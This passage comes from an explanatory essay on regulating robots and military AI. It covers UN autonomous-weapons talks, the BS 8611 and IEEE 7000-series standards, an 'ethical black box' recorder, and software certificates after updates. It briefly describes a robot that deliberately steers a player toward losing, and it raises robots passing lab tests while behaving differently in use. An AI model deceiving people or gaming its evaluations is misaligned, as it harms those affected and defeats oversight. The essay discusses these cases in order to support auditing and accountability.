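A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist reports that the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The decision lets the work continue, but the United States or Russia can still block a binding protocol at the end.

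Even a strong protocol might miss much of the military use of civilian AI. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. That description does not cover a language model that sorts intelligence, or a cloud service that stores a population's phone calls. It could cover a civilian drone that an army modifies to choose its own targets. The experts could address such conversions by requiring states to review a civilian system as a new weapon whenever they connect it to a weapon.

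### Ethical standards for robots

Standards are usually voluntary, but a law or a purchase contract can make them compulsory. The British standard BS 8611, published in 2016 and revised in 2023, helps designers look for ethical hazards in the same way as physical hazards such as sharp edges. Its examples include deception, loss of privacy and addiction to a robot. For each hazard, it suggests ways to reduce the risk and check the result. A designer could add inversion to the list and use an inversion test as the check. However, BS 8611 gives guidance rather than requirements, so a certificate of compliance would mean little.

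The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes a series of standards numbered from 7000. IEEE 7000 sets out a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning them into design requirements. A company can follow this process properly and still choose bad rules. IEEE 7001 is easier to test because it defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and courts. A buyer can therefore specify the level a robot must reach for each group. Neither standard prevents a later owner from changing the rules.

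### The ethical black box

In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed, what it decided and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could work out why it acted as it did.

When the aggressive robot in the shell game diverts a player from the correct button, an onlooker could take it for an honest mistake. A recording of the ethical layer would show that the robot had predicted the player's loss and still preferred that action to four others that would have let the player win. A mistaken robot would have predicted a win. If someone had given the robot false information, the recording would show that too.

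The recorder helps only after something has gone wrong, and if the person who altered the robot cannot also alter the recording. It needs its own protected hardware, and preferably someone other than the owner would hold a copy of the recording. In a care home, it would also record people at their most vulnerable. The maker could reduce this problem by deleting the camera images sooner than the layer's predictions and scores, but investigators would then be less able to check whether the predictions were reasonable.

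The Machinery Regulation will similarly require certain autonomous machines to record data on the safety decisions their software makes, and to keep it for a year. But this applies only to machines whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving". A robot with fixed, handwritten rules may be exempt, even though its decisions would be among the easiest to record and understand. A buyer of such a robot should ask for a recorder anyway.

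### What a certificate means after an update

Like a formal proof, a certificate applies only to the version that someone examined. Suppose a laboratory certifies version 4.1 of a care robot's software, and the maker then releases version 4.2. The certificate is evidence about 4.2 only if someone has established that the differences between the two versions do not matter.

Some certificates cover the manufacturer's quality procedures instead of a particular version. These remain valid after an update, but they show only that the manufacturer has a sound way of checking its software, not that a given update is safe. The Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification also excludes updates that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. The manufacturer must still keep the machine compliant, but it largely judges for itself which updates need a new assessment.

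A more useful certificate would list a separate fingerprint for each part of the software that affects the robot's ethics. These parts include the scoring rules, the module that predicts what people will do, and any model weights or policy text that the layer uses. An update that only improved battery performance would leave those fingerprints unchanged, though the laboratory should check that it cannot bypass the layer. Any change to the listed parts would suspend the certificate until the laboratory had repeated its tests, including the inversion test. With attestation, a hospital could check each morning that its robots were still running the certified parts.

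The certificate should also state the settings and uses that the laboratory tested, so that a robot certified for a care home is not treated as certified to guard a warehouse. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory tests but behaved differently on the road, so the laboratory should also test some robots after their owners have put them to work.

### Who bears the cost, and whom the law cannot reach

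One objection to such laws is that they burden honest makers while criminals ignore them. A small robotics company may have to pay for documentation and testing that someone building a hostile robot in a garage skips. The EU's lawmakers partly agree, acknowledging in the 2026 amendments that delays in preparing standards and national inspection systems made the burden of the AI Act "heavier than expected".

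But many of the people who might repurpose a machine are not criminals. The warehouse company has an address, insurance and customers, and would probably hesitate to take legal responsibility for a converted robot. The law also helps an honest maker refuse a customer who wants the rules switched off, because competitors have to refuse too. The objection is stronger for simple machines, because inverting their rules adds little danger but the paperwork costs just as much. Lawmakers could reserve the strictest duties for machines that an inversion test shows to be both easy to turn against people and dangerous once turned.

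The objection that these laws do not bind states is harder to answer. A government can exempt its own army, as the EU's members did in the AI Act, or block a treaty that needs its consent. Civilian law can still bind the companies that supply the army, but only until the government changes that law or orders them to cooperate.

Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to work outside the UN convention. Governments did this with land mines in 1997, when they negotiated a separate treaty after talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 several European countries near Russia decided to leave. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could change what most armies buy and what many companies are willing to sell, but it would have the least effect on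 the countries most likely to fight a major war. It would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can count mines, whereas a software update could remove the need for human approval from a whole fleet of drones overnight.
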